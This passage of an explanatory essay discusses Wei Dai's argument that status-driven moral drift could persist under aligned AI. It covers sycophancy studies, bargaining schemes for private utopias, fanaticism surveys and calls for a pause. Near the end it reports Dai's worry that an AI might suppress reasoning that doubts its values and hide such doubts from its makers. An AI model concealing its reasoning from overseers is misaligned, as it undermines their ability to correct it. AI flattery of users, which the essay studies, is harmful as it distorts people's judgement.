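| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

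Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, but from a very low base, and Llama's fell. El and Zou compared the audience's preferences with those of real people only for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

Populist rhetoric rose by an average of 9.8% across both models and training methods. This is almost exactly the factor of 1.1 in the toy example, but the match means little. The simulated audience never changed its own norms in response to the messages, so the experiment shows one round of outbidding rather than forty. It also measured what models write when an audience rewards them, not what the audience comes to believe.

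The research on certainty concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

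Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imaginary conflicts. Warning people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced their judgement just as much. Participants also preferred the sycophantic AI, which gives companies a reason to keep supplying it.

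But the comparison AI disapproved of people, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, also tested a neutral AI. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. The sycophantic AI left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not significantly more certain than the neutral one. It also made no detectable difference to their intellectual humility. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral AI.

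Users of the sycophantic AI were, however, slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. These differences may matter more for amplification than certainty does. Friends who push back help restrain a person's moral enthusiasms, and Ibrahim and colleagues worry that sycophantic AI could weaken the relationships that would otherwise limit its influence. So far, though, people in their study spent no less time with others.

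Neither team measured moral values, so their results can't show that AI has a lasting effect on them. Cheng and colleagues asked people about one quarrel straight after one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer, but asked about advice, relationships and humility. They also cite earlier work in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views, which is closer to what Dai fears. It would be more useful to know whether those views lasted a year.

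An AI that praises everything is also a bad adviser for someone who wants to win a status game, because it doesn't help them learn what the group will admire. Its praise might even make status games less intense, by giving people approval they would otherwise have to earn from one another. An adviser that was good at the game would be more like El and Zou's trained models, which learned what their audience wanted.

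Moral philosophy is a special case because philosophers gain esteem by arguing carefully, which is hard to fake. If an AI can write a careful argument for any conclusion, careful argument no longer distinguishes one philosopher from another. Philosophers might then start to admire good judgement instead, or loyalty to the right conclusions. Dai made a broader point to Christiano, that much of people's thinking and speech is ultimately motivated by the need to signal intelligence, loyalty and similar qualities. If AI assistants take over the competition, it is unclear what will motivate people to think about hard questions at all.

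Dai worries that this could lead to a future version of China's Cultural Revolution, assisted by AI. During the original, almost everyone who kept a diary, including Dai's parents, either burned it or had it used as evidence against them. Many people today could not destroy their equivalent of a diary. Dai thinks the Cultural Revolution ended because people grew exhausted from the extreme displays of virtue, Mao died and common sense returned, and that with AI, possibly none of these would happen next time. Someone who shared the worry replied that Mao can't have caused it alone, since Barack Obama couldn't have done the same in the United States however hard he tried. They suggested that poverty was another condition, and thought something similar might be possible in America in 20 years if trends continued.

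## Would an AI aligned to human values inherit the problem?

Even if status games form most people's moral views and sometimes push them to extremes, an aligned AI might still correct those views. One commenter under "Morality is Scary" pointed out that people who keep their autonomy can change their minds, especially if they can consult a superintelligent adviser. Dai replied that people might ask the AI to make them more moral, and that part of what they mean might be "having fewer doubts about their current moral beliefs".

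The young Koestler might well have asked for this. He wrote that only the occasional fear of losing faith again can disturb a convert's peace, and an AI could offer to remove that fear.

What the AI does next depends on what its makers aligned it to. If it follows requests, it removes the doubts, perhaps by supplying better arguments for what the person already believes. If it serves the person's current values, its response depends on why they want certainty. Someone who wants to end poverty, and thinks doubting the Party gets in the way, would want to know if the Party's policies were causing a famine. But a person who thinks doubt itself is wicked may not want to hear about it.

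People may also disagree about how to reflect, which complicates the seemingly safer option of serving the values they would have after reflection. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to questions such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks that different people might extend it differently even on reflection, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whom it should be aligned to.

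The philosopher Will MacAskill prefers a middle path between a wholly obedient AI and one with goals entirely its own. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that a wholly obedient AI is like a hammer, which works equally well on nails and heads. He would like AIs to help users reflect on their values and think about other people, without promoting a particular moral view. This might work well for people who don't have strong opinions and are happy to take guidance, and he expects there will be many of them. It is less promising for someone who has asked for fewer doubts, because they could switch to an AI that agrees to help.

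### A private utopia for everyone

In the most detailed reply to Dai, the commenter who thinks that people's values are largely genetic described an AI that would build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person liked. People who agreed on a utopia could share one. The commenter offered this as a lower bound on how well things could go, but admitted that some of the utopias might not be great by utilitarian standards.

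Dai objected that competing for status is a huge part of people's lives, so isolated utopias might not suit them. They might simulate low-status people to lord over, or simulate their enemies and punish them. The commenter answered that the AI would forbid simulating existing people without their consent, but conceded that it would allow invented underlings. This is a serious concession if those underlings can suffer. Only people alive when the AI is launched would take part in the bargain, so the underlings would have no protection unless some of those people cared about them.

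Dai also asked why a fair combination of everyone's values would include the ban on simulating real people. If a large bloc wanted to punish one person, and only that person and a few others objected, the ban might cover everyone but the victim.

Whether this happens depends on the rule for combining values. In the commenter's scheme, the AI works out a bargain among all living people, and if they can't agree, everyone dies. Each person's outcomes range from 0 for death to 1 for the best they could get. Suppose 1,001 people have private utopias worth 0.50 each. A thousand of them would rise to 0.51 if they could torment the last one, who would fall to 0.01.

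Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the outcome with the highest product of everyone's scores. The torment multiplies a thousand scores by 1.02 and one score by 0.02, so the product changes by a factor of

1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.02 ≈ 8 million

and the torment goes ahead. In fact, 198 tormentors would be enough. The victim's only guarantee is an outcome no worse than death.

Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining scores each person by how far they get towards their own best outcome. In this example, it makes the lowest score as high as possible. The lowest score is 0.50 without the torment and 0.01 with it, so the AI leaves the victim alone. However, very demanding people can distort this rule. If someone's ideal world would be a million times better for them than a private utopia, their private utopia scores only a millionth, and the AI might make everyone else much worse off to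 raise that score slightly.

The commenter later proposed a fix called "denosing", after nosy preferences about other people's lives. In a first round of bargaining, the AI treats each person's wishes about everyone else's experiences as already satisfied, so nobody gains by interfering. The result replaces death as the fallback if a second round fails. In that second round, people bargain with their real preferences, and nobody has to accept less than they got in the first.

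This would protect the victim in the example, even under Nash bargaining. But the commenter still wanted to reduce the influence of extreme outliers, and another participant saw no principled way to decide who counts as one. A rule that discounts people who are too willing to let the bargain fail might also discount altruists who worry about extreme suffering. The commenter was content to discount the wishes of negative utilitarians who would really stick to their position, but that position is close to the view of the part of Dai that finds aligned futures frightening.

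The AI also has to find out what people want, which they have reason to lie about. The commenter suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer to bargain for them. Dai replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive as their clients to call mediocre outcomes worse than death, in the hope of forcing better ones. If too many did this, no acceptable outcome would be left and everyone would die. The commenter agreed that the lawyers were not a satisfactory solution and mentioned perfect lie detectors, but wondered whether these could detect self-deception. Such detectors would do little about the problem Dai describes, because people who sincerely hold the values their group rewards aren't lying.

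Even if the bargain worked, Dai thought it would disappoint a utilitarian. Dai's rough guess was that the outcome would fall midway between paperclips and a true utopia on a logarithmic scale. If, for illustration, the paperclip world is worth 1 and utopia is worth a trillion, the midpoint is a million, which is only a millionth of utopia's value.

The commenter didn't mind disappointing utilitarians and doubted that any honest ones exist. The commenter also feared that a utilitarian superintelligence would kill everyone they loved and use the atoms to make happier minds. Dai isn't a utilitarian either, but thinks something like utilitarianism might turn out to be right, and wants a future that wouldn't look like a huge waste if it were. The bargain does little to address that worry, though it does more to address the fear of atrocity, at least for people who already exist.

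Private utopias might also make people less likely to improve their values. MacAskill told Wiblin that people with total power are less likely to reflect well, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others. The owner of a private utopia, surrounded by made-to-order companions, could be in much the same position.

### Moral truth and cautious AI

The commenter who said people could change their minds was also a moral realist, someone who thinks moral questions have objectively right answers. They believed that well-being is objective and measurable, and that no deep boundary separates one person from another, so even a selfish person has reason to want a universe full of happy minds. In their view, a superintelligent AI would discover this, and an aligned one would tell anyone who asked. It could also let people experience a little of that happiness to make the idea less frightening.

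Even if all of this is true, people still have to ask the AI about ethics and accept its answer. Those who want fewer doubts may not ask, and the commenter granted that a small group in charge of the AI might censor questions about ethics because the answers scared them. AIs may also give different people different answers, and Dai has wondered what Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy.

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good. In a 2026 interview with the research group Forethought, he said he expects this to converge eventually with what people would want on reflection. But he doesn't think intelligence alone will lead AIs to good values, and he warns that selecting against moral conclusions that look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. If Dai is right about status, what looks weird to the people doing the selecting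 will depend partly on what they admire.

Another commenter suggested that AI should avoid optimizing hard for values that people don't yet understand. It would act on relatively clear ones, such as preventing extinction, and avoid strange or very high-impact plans while humanity went on reflecting. The commenter called this "anti-goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. At its strictest, this restriction would be like pressing the AI's stop button. People could relax it and let the AI do more as they came to understand their values better. The commenter accepted that a great deal of potential value might be wasted in the meantime.

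This answers Dai more directly than the private utopias do, because a cautious AI would presumably not build somebody a world full of simulated enemies. Dai found the idea interesting but remained sceptical. Preventing existential catastrophe is not a well-understood goal if it includes keeping values from being corrupted or locked in too early, since somebody has to decide which changes count as corruption.

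Carlsmith takes a similar position to the cautious commenter. He thinks people don't need to solve philosophy now, or even know how they would solve it, as long as they take the next few steps well. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. He worries about mistakes that lead permanently down the wrong path, and his main example is an AI with a mistaken idea of what counts as manipulation. Dai's hard case is difficult here too, because it isn't obvious whether making someone more certain at their own request is manipulation or help.

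### What a bad aligned future might look like

The reader who complained that "Morality is Scary" lacked a concrete scenario would also have welcomed a toy model of how a society with aligned AI might reason its way to disaster.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes something close to this scenario. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means necessary. By its count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatics resist reflection and may endorse their values even after idealization, so the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully does what a fanatic wants. For example, an AI that only followed requests would comply if a movement asked it to protect members from doubt, then to make their beliefs permanent, and finally to punish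 unbelievers for ever.

The report includes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. They also chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. These respondents made up 11% to 14% of those surveyed in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

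These figures would support Dai's fears, but Dai didn't believe some of them. One result seemed to mean that a quarter of people in China think at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal unbearable pain. Dai said this was so crazy that there must be another explanation, such as people answering at random. After a clarification, Dai still suspected that the Chinese answers were noisier than the British and American ones, even after the researchers filtered out careless respondents. Also, someone who agrees with a statement about hell in a questionnaire would not necessarily create one.

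The scenario involves only fanatics, while Dai's argument is about most people. According to the report, fanatics start from a weak position, reason badly and struggle to form broad coalitions. They might still control part of the universe permanently. Prosperity may not solve the problem. David Althaus, writing on the EA Forum, agreed that status games that one side can win only at another's expense could become more common as scarcity declines. He added that once nobody needs a job, people may disagree less about how to create jobs and more about what they ultimately value.

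### How much bad reasoning could cost

In their May 2021 exchange, Dai and Christiano each estimated how much of the future's potential value humanity would lose by failing to reason well about what it wants. Dai said "easily >50%". Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little to reduce the hard ones.

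Dai and Christiano differ mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas, which also divided them over drifting standards of reasoning. Dai read Christiano's numbers as implying that almost everyone eventually "snaps out of" bad ideas, and asked what would cause this. Christiano thought the main danger behind the easy failures was that people could lock in a mistaken view before correcting it.

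Suppose everyone starts with a seriously mistaken view, and each year has some chance of correcting it and some chance of locking it in. If correction is four times as likely as lock-in, about 20% of people end up stuck, which matches Christiano's total. If the two are equally likely, half of people do. AI could raise either chance, by helping people find their mistakes or by helping them make their beliefs permanent.

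This is why Christiano was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. He thought totalitarian governments accounted for only a small part of the danger, and he wasn't sure a global democracy would do better on this point. He was more optimistic than Dai overall, but he thought the loss of value from bad deliberation was comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that the problem received ten to a hundred times less investment.

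MacAskill's estimate, which Dai quotes, is more pessimistic than either. He puts the expected value of the future at 5% to 10% of what it could be, assuming humanity survives. His figure covers every way of falling short, so it isn't directly comparable. Dai is similarly pessimistic but reluctant to give a number.

### A long pause and better philosophy

Dai's preferred remedy is to pause AI development and use the time to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and what makes reasoning about them good. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that people may need to solve metaphilosophy to defend themselves against AI-powered persuasion, and that solving it could take at least several decades. Dai also worries that researchers who try to solve such problems without a pause will come to depend on their solutions for status and income, which would make it harder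 to agree on a pause later.

One commenter there answered that no achievable pause would be more than a "speed bump". Another doubted that even decades would be enough to solve problems people have worked on for centuries. A third warned that endless scepticism would prevent progress, because every useful idea starts out half-baked.

One person told Dai that a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful later, once AI was good enough to help with the problems. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would make later ones easier. Dai also fears that AI will be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or science, because training requires plentiful data or quick feedback and philosophy has neither. Such an AI might slow philosophy down by producing convincing but bad arguments. But Dai has noted that philosophy could speed up more than science, since philosophers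 don't have to wait for experiments.

Alignment training might make the problem worse. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, published in December 2025, Dai writes that an AI might learn to suppress any reasoning that cast doubt on the values its makers gave it. It might also realize that it should be less certain it ought to align with humans, and hide that realization from them.

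Dai thinks a solution to metaphilosophy would need to be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it, which would be hard if many people's status depends on not changing their minds. In 2021 Dai suggested to Christiano that people might not need to solve metaphilosophy in a technical sense if they could work out good norms of reasoning, including what counts as manipulation, and get enough others to adopt them. Dai thought almost nobody was working on either approach.
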